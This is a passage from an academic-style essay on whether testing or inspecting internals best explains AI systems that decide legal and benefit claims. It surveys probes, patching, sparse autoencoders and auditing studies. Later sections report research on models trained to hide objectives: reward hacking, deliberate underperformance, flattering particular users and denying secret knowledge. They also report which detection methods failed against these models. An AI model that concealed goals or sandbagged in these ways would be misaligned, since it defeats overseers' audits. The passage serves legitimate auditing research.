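When Steging and colleagues trained their tort networks on 5,000 cases, the versions with one and two hidden layers both got all 1,024 cases right in all 50 runs. The smaller network has 132 weights and the larger has 390, so they cannot be doing exactly the same calculation. A printed table of the 1,024 answers would also match their results, without any calculation.

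The philosopher Ned Block used an extreme version of such a table to argue that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would converse as well as a person while only looking up lines its programmers had written.

The law has less reason than Block to care whether a suggested answer came from a network or a table, because a judge can give reasons for a correct result equally well in either case. A fully tested system also could not hide discrimination based on the facts it receives. If nationality were an eleventh fact, and changing it never altered an answer, nobody would be worse off because of their nationality.

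An obvious counterexample is a judge who tosses a coin and then writes flawless reasons for the result. The losing party could fairly complain even if the result was correct. One ground for complaint is that the coin could have landed the other way, which doesn't apply to the table because it gives the correct answer every time. The other is that nobody considered the case. That complaint would also apply to a judge who adopted a perfectly tested system's draft without reading the file, and inspecting the system would not answer it.

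A complete run can prove that a model's rationale is sound, but it does not show how the model produces its answers. That process matters again when the law changes. If the legislature added an exception for minors, the number of cases would double to 2,048, and the table would have no answers for half of them, while a programmer who had coded the statute would add one line.

Tests of almost any real system leave some cases untried. For those cases, knowing how the system works could be evidence about what it will do. If an inspector could establish that a benefit model compares capital with a single threshold of £3,000, the agency would not have to test every amount. A tester who tries £2,999 and £3,001 assumes that the answer changes only once, which the outputs at those two amounts do not prove.

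### Zerilli's defence of explanation by reasons

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that people can often judge a decision without a detailed account of the process. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of how best to predict a chess program's moves. An engineer could work from the electronics or the code, but it is far easier to treat the program as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. Anyone who can rank the 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst can expect the program to choose one of the top few. Dennett calls this method of prediction the intentional stance. It does not require the program to have desires in the way a person does.

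Zerilli thinks an explanation of this kind is often sufficient if it gives reasons people can follow and also predicts what the system will do with other inputs. One of his examples is software that scores the risk of reoffending. If a prisoner knew that the software counted Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing as signs of criminality, the prisoner could challenge the score without understanding the hidden layers.

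Zerilli holds that a cited factor really played a part only if someone could reliably predict the same outcome from it when events were replayed. This is close to a rationale check, and it requires more than reasons that sound good. A language model's written reasons would meet his standard only if they also predicted its answers in other cases.

However, his standard of accuracy is too loose for an appeal. He requires predictions to be significantly better than chance and no worse than those people could make from a human official's reasons, although he admits that it may be impossible to measure how well human reasons predict. For the benefit model that requires everyone to be 65, the explanation "it applies the statutory ages" would correctly predict 97.5% of answers when ages are spread evenly and only age is in doubt. That is far better than chance, and any lawyer would accept the reason.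 But the explanation is wrong about women aged 60 to 64, who are the people with grounds for appeal. An explanation has to predict well for the kind of case in dispute, and a high average does not guarantee this.

Zerilli accepts that some situations call for a deeper account, such as when engineers need to repair a malfunction. People may also know a system's reason and still not know how to interpret it. In one medical dataset, patients with asthma were more likely to recover from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. A system that rated them as low-risk could therefore have put them in danger. The explanation for their higher recovery rate came from knowledge of hospitals, and a complete reading of the system's weights would not have supplied it.

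He also assumes good faith, arguing that these systems are "not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations". He is writing about supervised systems, which learn from labelled cases, and the assumption is safe for a small benefit network. It is less safe for a court's language model if some such models behave differently when tested.

### Do critics hold machines to a higher standard than judges?

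Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people ask too much of software because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the argument in two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if they are, the demand that they become more transparent is mistaken.

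Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues also think people demand more of algorithms than of each other because they overestimate how well they understand each other. But if people overestimate how well they understand judges, they could ask more of judges instead of less of software. European judges already have to give reasons, so the comparison fits them less well than it fits recruiters.

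An article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum, also makes a practical argument for one standard. If public authorities keep the human standard of explanation, it argues, they remain fully responsible for their decisions however these were produced, and people can question those decisions in ordinary language. That rule is sensible for the letter a claimant receives, but it doesn't settle what an agency should find out before sending such letters in large numbers.

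Hill accepts for the sake of argument that machines and people are equally opaque, but rejects the second premise. His concern is what the hidden process might do. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar conditions, so their hidden workings are fairly stable and much the same from one person to the next. AI systems learn from very different data, have different designs and change quickly. His most dramatic example is an AI that destroys humanity while carrying out its instructions. He also gives an example closer to the work of a benefits office, which is that human prejudice takes predictable forms, whereas an AI system may produce new forms of discrimination and new ways of hiding them.

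Gillies similarly points out that networks can make mistakes a person would not. Changing a few pixels in a photograph, too slightly for anyone to notice, can make a network classify an elephant as a car. Courts developed procedures such as appeals and the removal of judges with a personal interest through long experience with human judges' mistakes. These procedures aren't designed to detect a model that changes its prediction because of a square bracket. Testers can miss such errors too, because they first think of the errors a person would make.

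This is the best reply to the double-standard argument, but it justifies demanding more evidence about software, not necessarily inspecting it. Software is more stable than a judge in one respect, because a tester can rerun the same cases on it as long as its weights and settings stay the same. Inspecting a network also doesn't violate anyone's privacy, whereas scanning a judge's brain would. So it is reasonable to ask more of the software, and extensive testing can supply part of the missing evidence.

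### Knowing how and knowing why

Gillies asks what kind of knowledge a trained network provides. He starts with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea of knowing how, for example how to play chess or speak Italian. People can have this knowledge without being able to state any rules, and we check it by watching them perform. Knowledge with a rationale also needs a justification. Ancient observers knew from experience that night follows day, but astronomers can explain it by the earth's rotation and can therefore also work out where the pattern will fail. A judge needs knowledge with a rationale, because an appeal court may examine the reasons for the verdict.

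Gillies concludes that neural networks provide knowledge how but generally no rationale. He considers this acceptable for translation, where a person will notice a bizarre mistake, but objects to using such a system to choose job candidates. An unsuccessful candidate may sue for discrimination, and the employer would then have to give reasons that the system can't provide. He adds that, without a rationale people can understand, biases learned from past appointments may go undetected.

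On this account, a rationale check is a well-designed test of performance. Passing it shows that the network can apply the age condition, much as winning a game shows that someone can play chess, but it doesn't give the network the kind of knowledge a judge needs.

One answer is that the rationale can come from outside the network. In a benefits office, the statute supplies it, and an official who refuses a claim can cite the condition the claimant failed. The rationale check then tests the network on each statutory condition separately. Such testing also partly addresses the worry about hidden bias, because a tester can look for the effect of race or sex without a readable rationale.

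Gillies, following the philosopher Emily Sullivan, similarly accepts that people can partly understand a network through their knowledge of its training data. The developers of Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records, found that it had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes. They suspected that the frequency of diabetes tests was a poor predictor, because doctors often screen for the disease at routine check-ups. They could form this hypothesis from their knowledge of the records, without reading the network's weights.

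But a rationale borrowed from the statute is more limited than the astronomers' theory. The rotation of the earth explains the pattern people observed, so it also predicts where the pattern breaks down. The statute did not produce the network's answers, so it can't be used to predict where they will go wrong. For example, an official can read in the statute that a woman qualifies at 60, but if the network treats women of 60 differently when their files contain an old office code, the official can't learn that from the statute.

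## Looking inside the model

Someone who knows how a system works may be able to predict its answers in untested cases. Researchers can now find legal concepts in a language model's internal activity, change that activity and see whether the answer changes. But showing that a model represents a legal condition is much easier than showing that its decisions depend on it. The few published studies of models on legal tasks have mostly shown only that the models represent such conditions.

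### Running the network backwards

Bench-Capon could learn little from his network's raw weights, so he trained a network on the data with the outcome as the input and the 64 facts as the outputs. He then looked at the value it produced for each fact when the claimant was eligible. All values ran from 0 to 1, and a fact that made no difference should come out near 0.5, so he ranked the facts by their distance from 0.5.

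| Fact | Output | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse of the patient | 0.995 | 0.495 |
| Absent from the UK | 0.016 | 0.484 |
| Five contribution years | 0.797 to 0.920 | 0.297 to 0.420 |
| Capital | 0.118 | 0.382 |
| Age | 0.779 | 0.279 |
| Noise attribute 8 | 0.776 | 0.276 |
| Noise attribute 16 | 0.720 | 0.220 |
| Sex | 0.354 | 0.146 |
| In-patient or out-patient | 0.409 | 0.091 |
| Distance | 0.560 | 0.060 |

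Bench-Capon found this fairly encouraging, since most of the relevant facts were near the top. But two noise attributes ranked above sex, and neither distance nor patient type was in his top twelve.

The list may also reveal little about the network that decides the claims. On Bench-Capon's description, the reversed network learned from the cases, so it should simply produce the average facts of eligible claimants. The figures fit this. With the ranges that Steging and colleagues later used, eligible claimants average about 0.15 for capital, 0.8 for age and 0.83 for each contribution year. Anyone could calculate these averages without a network, and age would rank high even if the deciding network ignored it, as two of Bench-Capon's first three did. (Steging and colleagues describe the method differently, as running the trained network itself in reverse.)

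The distance condition would stay hidden even if the network had learned it perfectly. Half of the eligible claimants are visiting in-patients, and their distances average about 50 miles, so both facts come out near 0.5. Steging and colleagues point out that the condition is a variation of XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Any method that scores each input by its own relation to the outcome will therefore miss it. SHAP does credit both facts in an individual case, but it doesn't show how they combine.

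The obvious remedy is to score combinations of inputs. The 64 inputs make only 2,016 pairs, which a computer can check quickly, but 7.6 million sets of five. Bench-Capon concluded that evidence from a network's internals is more useful for evaluating a hypothesis about its rule than for forming one. Modern methods have reduced this problem but have not eliminated it.

### Two networks that agree on every case

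Suppose two small networks compute only whether the distance condition is met. Each receives two inputs, "in" (1 for an in-patient, 0 for an out-patient) and "near" (1 for under 50 miles, 0 for 50 or more).

Network A has two hidden nodes. One switches on for "in and near" and the other for "out and far", and the network approves the claim if either is on. Network B has a single hidden node that adds the two inputs. Its output is (total − 1)², which is 1 when the total is 0 or 2 and 0 when the total is 1.

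| Claim | A: "in and near" | A: "out and far" | B: total | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-patient, near | 1 | 0 | 2 | Approve |
| In-patient, far | 0 | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| Out-patient, near | 0 | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| Out-patient, far | 0 | 1 | 0 | Approve |

No test from outside can tell these networks apart, because both give the same decision in all four possible cases. An inspector can easily distinguish them by changing their internals. Switching off A's "out and far" node makes A refuse the spouses of distant out-patients and leaves its other decisions unchanged. B has no part that deals only with out-patients. Fixing B's total at 0 makes it approve everyone, and fixing it at 1 makes it refuse everyone.

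The statute specifies who qualifies, and both networks approve exactly those people, so both apply it correctly, even if a lawyer might prefer A because it follows the wording of the rule. An official who remembered the condition as "both or neither" would also be applying the law correctly. The difference could matter if a programmer later entered 0.5 for an unknown distance, because A and B might treat that value differently.

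### Probes

A language model is far too large to read node by node. As it processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read one concept from those numbers. To build one for "the claimant is over pension age", a researcher would:

1. Write many claims in which this is true and many in which it is false.
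2. Run the model on them and save the activations h at one layer.
3. Fit weights w and a constant b so that p = σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 when the concept is present and close to 0 when it is absent.
4. Test the probe on claims that played no part in the fitting.

A linear probe doesn't change the language model. It uses the same formula as a single node in Bench-Capon's networks, and it is deliberately simple. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains that this simplicity lets a probe read what the model encodes without learning the task itself. The paper also kept all the material from one question together when dividing the data, so no probe was tested on a chain of reasoning that had partly appeared in its training data. A legal tester should likewise keep different versions of one claim together.

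In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) built probes for 26 factors from American trade-secret law, such as "the plaintiff adopted no security measures". Language models wrote and labelled 6,992 short passages that each expressed a factor and 901 that expressed none. People who checked 220 of the passages agreed with 217 of the labels. The researchers then probed three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B.

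The probes had AUC scores between 0.998 and 1.000 on new passages. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every passage with the factor ranks above every passage without it. But a classifier that only counted words and pairs of words was also nearly perfect, so the probes may have picked up the vocabulary of security measures, not the legal concept. Zhang and Ashley suggest a better test, using passages that keep the wording but change the legal facts, for instance by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

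Even a probe that passed that test would show only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it, a distinction made in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). For example, a probe can read B's total from network A's nodes, because the total always equals 1 plus the "in and near" node minus the "out and far" node, but no node in A computes it. In a language model, according to *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a position in the text can also collect information from earlier words without any later step reading it.

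### Reading the verdict as it forms

Researchers can also track which verdict is most likely while the model is still writing its reasons. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, took the model's hidden state at the end of each sentence and applied the model's final output step to it, which gives the words the model would most likely produce if it had to answer at that point. They then looked for the sentence after which the most likely verdict stopped changing.

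In one experiment, researchers gave each of six open models 30 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They asked whether the state had violated Article 8 (private and family life), then asked the same about Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment) on identical facts. No model's verdict settled before the model had named the article, mainly because the models tended to restate it in their opening sentence. After the verdict had settled, the models named the article again in only 20% to 70% of cases.

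Changing the article changed the verdict in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. Only rewording the question changed it in 14% to 23% of cases for five of the models, so the verdicts depended somewhat on the article. An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts can violate both articles or neither. When the researchers replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" in a set of American precedents, the models changed their answers at most 22% of the time. This low rate is weak evidence of a fault, because the surrounding text stayed the same and a careful reader might also have kept the same answer.

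The most informative figures in this study come from swapping the article and comparing outputs, which requires no access to the model's internals. Inspecting the hidden states added information about timing. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the model's internal representation of the article causes its verdict.

### Interventions

To find out whether a model uses something, a researcher has to change it and watch the output. In activation patching, the researcher copies internal activity from one run of the model into another. Suppose an agency wants to know whether its model uses sex in the age condition:

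1. It runs the claim of a woman of 50, whom the model refuses, and saves the activity that carries her sex.
2. It runs the claim of a man of 62, whom the model also refuses, and replaces the corresponding activity with hers.
3. It checks whether the model now approves the claim.

An approval would be strong evidence that the model combined her sex with his age, as the rule requires for a woman of 62. Neither original run produced an approval, so the patch could not simply have copied a finished answer. The agency should also try the patch on a man of 55, who should still be refused.

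*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) describes a similar safeguard. The researchers copied the model's internal activity from a prompt that stated a constraint explicitly into prompts that did not. They counted a patch as successful only if it shifted the model's preference by more than a set amount when the constraint applied, and by no more than that amount when they had removed the constraint. Without the second requirement, a patch that pushed every answer in the same direction would count as a success.

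Researchers can also join the early layers of one version of a model to the later layers of another, as *Represented but misread* (2026) describes. If an update made a model for deciding benefit claims worse, this could help show whether the update changed how the model represents the facts or how it turns them into an answer.

**Silencing neurons.** Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, tried to find the neurons that seven open models need to answer legal questions. They scored each neuron by estimating how far the probability of the correct answer would fall if the neuron's output were zero. The estimate is the neuron's activation multiplied by the rate at which that probability changes with the activation. They then set the outputs of the top-scoring 0.5% of neurons to zero and, for comparison, did the same with an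 equal number of random neurons. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | US holdings: normal | Top neurons off | Random neurons off | Swiss exams: normal | Top neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.8 | 0.2 | 65.0 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 43.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.3 | 7.2 | 62.6 | 39.8 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.0 | 15.0 | 46.6 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
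| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 |

Onami and colleagues conclude that silencing the identified neurons destroys performance while silencing random ones does not, but their results are much less consistent than that. Silencing random neurons tripled Qwen3-8B's score on the Swiss exams and cut Llama's by almost three-quarters. The near-zero scores are also suspicious, because the questions on American holdings have five options, so a model that had lost all its legal knowledge but could still guess would get about 20% right. A model that scores 0% has probably stopped giving usable answers.

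The experiment therefore shows that the models need these neurons to answer exam questions, but not that the neurons encode legal knowledge. To show that a model uses a particular legal condition, researchers would have to silence part of the model and find that the outcome changes in cases that depend on that condition but not in other cases. Silencing a neuron by setting it to zero may also give it an abnormal value, so some researchers set it to its average instead.

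In steering, a researcher adds a pattern to the model's internal activity, such as the average difference in activity between files with Black-sounding and white-sounding names. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-12B made equal credit decisions for both groups, although its internal activity still distinguished them. Steering towards the Black-name pattern turned approvals of applicants with white-sounding names into refusals much more effectively than steering in the opposite direction turned refusals of applicants with Black-sounding names into approvals.

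An agency should treat this as a warning rather than proof of discrimination, because the ordinary decisions were equal and steering may push a model into states that no real file produces. Karvonen and Marks found that bias absent under a simple prompt appeared under a realistic one, and a model that still represents race internally could behave the same way. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) applies the method to several decision tasks, including a judicial one, using steering to introduce race and gender into otherwise neutral prompts.

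### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units for a legal explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that re-describes the model's activity as a combination of features. It has many thousands of features to choose from but uses only a few at a time, in the hope that each will stand for one recognisable concept. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a standard version of what its training minimises:

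‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

Here x is the model's real activity, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and zᵢ is the strength of feature i. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them.

Zhang and Ashley used ready-made autoencoders with 16,384 to 65,536 features to look for the trade-secret factors. In the middle layer they examined, the best single feature for each factor gave an average AUC of about 0.95 in all three models. Five selected features gave about 0.99, while five random ones gave between 0.53 and 0.58. So a handful of features contains most of the information that the full probes had extracted.

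But the features did not always match legal distinctions. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best indicator of two different factors: that someone could have reverse-engineered the information, and that the defendant actually did. Labelling it "reverse engineering" would identify the topic correctly but miss the distinction the parties were arguing about. Because the label looks reasonable, it takes someone who knows trade-secret law to notice the problem.

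Sparse autoencoders have other weaknesses:

- Different autoencoders can split the same activity into different features. Leask and colleagues put the problem in the title of a 2025 paper, cited in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), which states that these tools "do not find canonical units of analysis".
- The reconstruction is only approximate, so the part it leaves out may include something that affected the decision.
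- They require extensive training, which Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, say makes them expensive to compute and hard to evaluate.
- A feature that indicates a concept does not necessarily control the model's use of it. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) describes features as only sometimes useful for changing a model's behaviour.

Defenders reply that the fault may lie more with the labels than with the features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) concedes that optimism about sparse autoencoders has faded, but reports that with labels chosen by a new method, steering with the features worked about as well as a baseline that used LoRA, a form of retraining that needs little compute. This result is a good answer to the claim that features have no effect on outputs, and it confirms that steering depends heavily on correct labels. To test a feature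 labelled as a legal factor, researchers could suppress it and see whether the model stops relying on that factor when it compares two cases. Zhang and Ashley propose this experiment but have not run it.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is an attempt to trace the whole path from a prompt to an answer. Its points are features, and its lines represent estimates of how strongly each feature contributed to the next. In the best-known example, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) retells, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

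A similar graph for the hospital-visit benefit might lead from "woman" and "62" to "over pension age" and then to "entitled", which would be close to what a lawyer means by a line of reasoning. But the graph's connections are often estimates. *ADAG* (2026) explains that researchers use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, because they take less computation than real interventions. An inspector would still have to replace "over pension age" with "under pension age" and check that the approval becomes a refusal. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so the path for a woman of 62 would not show what happens to a woman of 59.

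Attribution graphs also take a lot of labour, because people have to interpret the features and group related ones. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to do this work. Its groups scored as well as human ones on automated measures of interpretability. On questions like the one about Dallas, it found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. The intermediate step in a legal decision will often be less familiar than the name of a state, and none of the legal studies above traces a decision in this way.

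### When several accounts fit one network

Even after one inspector has found a convincing account and confirmed it with interventions, another might find a different account that passes the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three nodes each on XOR, which is the distance condition with "far" coded as 1 instead of "near".

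Researchers first searched a network for circuits, which are parts that still give every correct answer when the rest is removed. They found 85 circuits, and the nodes of each could be consistently interpreted as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of some 45,500 interpretations. They then started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. This search found 159 such places, with perfect matches for both algorithms.

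Network A shows how this can happen. An inspector could treat its two nodes as a single variable, equal to 1 plus the "in and near" node minus the "out and far" node. This variable is the same as B's total, and copying both nodes from one claim to another changes the answer exactly as it would if A were counting. One inspector could therefore report that A recognises two kinds of claim and another that it counts, and interventions would support both reports.

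The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two nodes to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number. The researchers acknowledge that their networks are toy models compared with language models, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at a larger scale should show why.

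Defenders of inspection can answer that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, as long as it lets engineers predict what the model will do and change it reliably. This argument is convincing for repairs. An agency that wants its model to stop using nationality can make the change, rerun the tests and see whether it worked, even if another explanation would have led to the same repair.

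The reply is weaker when the agency wants to infer answers to cases it hasn't tested. Two accounts that match on every tested case may differ on the next one, and the agency would have no basis for choosing between them. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an inspector to show that the parts of the model an account leaves out have no effect, and checking one account by several independent methods. These standards would narrow the choice, but nobody has shown that they would leave only one account.

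### Who matches the features to the law?

All these methods depend on someone to connect a pattern of numbers with a legal concept. Hornischer and Leitgeb propose a more systematic way to do this, which treats each neuron as a reason for or against a proposition. They run the network on a set of cases, record the neuron's activation in each, and calculate how far those activations should shift someone's belief in the proposition:

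strength = ½ log (odds after ÷ odds before)

If a neuron raised the odds that a claimant is over pension age from even to 9 to 1, its strength would be about 1.1. The method only requires running the network, so it takes much less computation than training a sparse autoencoder. The researchers tested it by altering neurons in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. For every digit except 1, altering the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against the correct digit always stopped the network from predicting that digit. Making the network switch to a chosen digit succeeded about 60% of the time for most digits.

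Someone still has to specify which legal condition to look for inside the model. "Over pension age" means a different age for men and women, and an inspector who didn't know this could find a neuron for "over 65" and report that the model had learned the condition. Building a probe takes the same legal knowledge as building a dedicated test set, because the probe's examples have to separate the condition from everything that usually accompanies it.

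An advantage of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs is that they can reveal a feature nobody asked about. If a model refused claims because they contained a closed office's code, a graph of one such refusal might include a feature for the code. But the inspector would first have to pick a claim that contains the code, and the outside tests failed at this same step. Automation would help, and Patel and colleagues have already had a language model annotate 1,000 graphs and flag the interesting ones for people to review. But if one claim in 100,000 contains the code, a random sample of 1,000 claims has only about a 1% chance of including one.

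## Choosing the evidence a system needs

An agency with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on testing a system and how much on inspecting its internals. Researchers have compared the two by hiding a rule, a habit or a secret in a language model and asking investigators to find it. Testing has usually worked as well as inspection or better, but inspection helped when a model gave false reasons for its answers. Sometimes an agency can avoid this trade-off by choosing a system whose workings people can read.

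### Contests between outside and inside methods

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators try to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues held in 2025. The model had been trained to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it. So people can uncover concealed behaviour, but four teams are too few to show which tools are worth using, since teams also differ in skill. In another game, held by Taylor and colleagues, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

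Human teams can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and had been trained not to admit it. The investigator could chat with the target, usually had one extra tool, and got ten guesses.

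With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and all three work without reading or changing the target's internal activity. A helper model writes many varied openings, such as the first words of an answer or of a user's message, and the target completes them. Tools that read or changed the target's internal activity did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of targets, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on those with the most thorough training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool of either kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

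One of the hidden behaviours resembles that of the benefit model that refuses every claim carrying a closed office's code. The target gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. Plain chat rarely revealed this, and none of the tools for inspecting the target's internals helped. But when the investigator had the target write users' messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this method, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A language model trained on an agency's old files might reveal an unexpected office code in the same way if someone had it write typical refused claims. A small benefit network can't write text, so the method would not work on it.

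In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) set a task much closer to a benefit rule. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each model followed its own hidden decision tree, which used one to four of the fields. Some models were trained to give true reasons, some to give false reasons that cited other fields, and some were not trained to give reasons. An investigator saw ten random cases with the model's decisions and had to predict its decisions on new cases. The table shows the percentage the investigator predicted correctly.

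| What the investigator used | No training in reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cases only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Cases and the model's stated reasons (outside) | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Cases and the best gradient method (inside) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Cases and sparse-autoencoder features (inside) | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| A program that searches for decision trees that fit the cases (outside) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

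Each figure has a margin of about two points. The stated reasons were the best evidence when they were true, but false ones were worse than no evidence. The gradient method, which estimates how strongly the decision responds to each field, helped in all three set-ups. Most other tools for inspecting the internals gave no reliable benefit. Models are known to represent information they don't use, and these tools' scores largely reflected which field was being examined, regardless of whether the rule used it.

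The last row matters most for law. The search program used neither the model's internals nor its reasons, only the cases and the fact that the rule was a decision tree. When the reasons were false, it did practically as well as the best method that used the internals. Someone testing a benefits system usually knows far more than the form of the rule, can choose the cases, and can run more than ten. With only three cases, the gradient method beat cases alone by about ten points, and this lead shrank as the number of cases grew.

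In a third comparison, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to use a secret while denying they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Starting the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" let an investigator identify the gender, or a coded instruction in another model, more than 90% of the time. Methods that inspect the models' internals also helped, but less. When the secret was a single word and the investigator asked for it directly, every method largely failed. In an earlier draft of the paper, the internal methods had looked unrealistically good on the secret word because the narrow training data had left an artificial trace in the models' activity.

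None of these three studies concerns law, and all of them used flaws that researchers had planted. A bias that a model picked up from thousands of old case files may leave a fainter trace and so be harder to find by any method. The best outside tools also require the tester to write the start of the model's answer, which an ordinary account on a commercial service may not allow. The way to judge inspection does carry over to law. An agency should compare the results of inspection with those of a good outside test on the same budget, because a weak test makes any inspection look valuable.

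There is also some contrary evidence, part of it from simulated judicial trials. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* reports that steering revealed substantial dependence on protected attributes in four decision tasks, even where standard tests that changed the text showed little or no bias. A different outside test then confirmed risks that the standard one had missed. Outside testing could therefore reveal the bias, but the first test had changed the wrong words, and inspection was useful because it showed that more testing was needed.

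### How much access auditors need

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to submit cases. They want auditors to have white-box access to the weights and internal activity, and "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

They mainly argue that a limited number of queries can show that a fault exists but can't rule one out without further assumptions. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the fault. Auditors who see only outputs can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. Access to gradients lets auditors search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, which is often more efficient than guessing.

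Casper and colleagues also consider a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is fairly strong evidence that the model doesn't treat conservatives and liberals differently. Probes like this are more convincing when they fail to find information than when they find it, because a model can't use information it doesn't have. The inspector would still have to show that the probe could have found the information if it was there. A language model that has just read a file stating the claimant's nationality will almost certainly represent that nationality internally, so this kind of evidence will rarely be available to a court.

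The training data may be more useful to a benefits agency than the weights. With the old files, a clerk could count refusals by office code in an afternoon and find the closed office, which testing and inspection would probably miss.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) more modestly treats the ability to submit cases as the minimum an audit requires and leaves open when auditors need more. Submitting cases works on any kind of model, shows the system's actual behavior, and carries less risk than stronger access. Casper and colleagues also accept that submitting cases is useful, so the two papers are closer than their titles suggest.

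Developers object that auditors could leak a valuable model. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work at the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors would add legal protection. These are reasonable answers, but the server arrangement still needs research because some outputs that look harmless could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

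The stronger objection to inspecting a system's internals is the amount of work it takes. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the raw results of their internal tools in several stages before an investigator could use them. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent try to improve on the best gradient method, and it gained one or two points after 78 attempts over about 25 hours. On this evidence, an agency with money for one more month of work would usually do better to spend it on tests than on internals. The AI Act sets roughly the same order for regulators. But the comparisons don't weaken the case for seeing the training data and documentation, which take little effort to read.

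### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain unreadable ones, whether through tests or inspection. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field grew up around low-stakes tasks such as online advertising, and questions whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box.

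The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. For predicting reoffending, the loss is small. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, built short scoring systems that were as accurate as the best black boxes for many purposes. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) compared the best readable and unreadable models on data from two places:

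| Data | Gap in AUC, two-year predictions | Gap in AUC, six-month predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Broward County, Florida | 0.3 to 1.7 points | 0.2 to 2.6 points |
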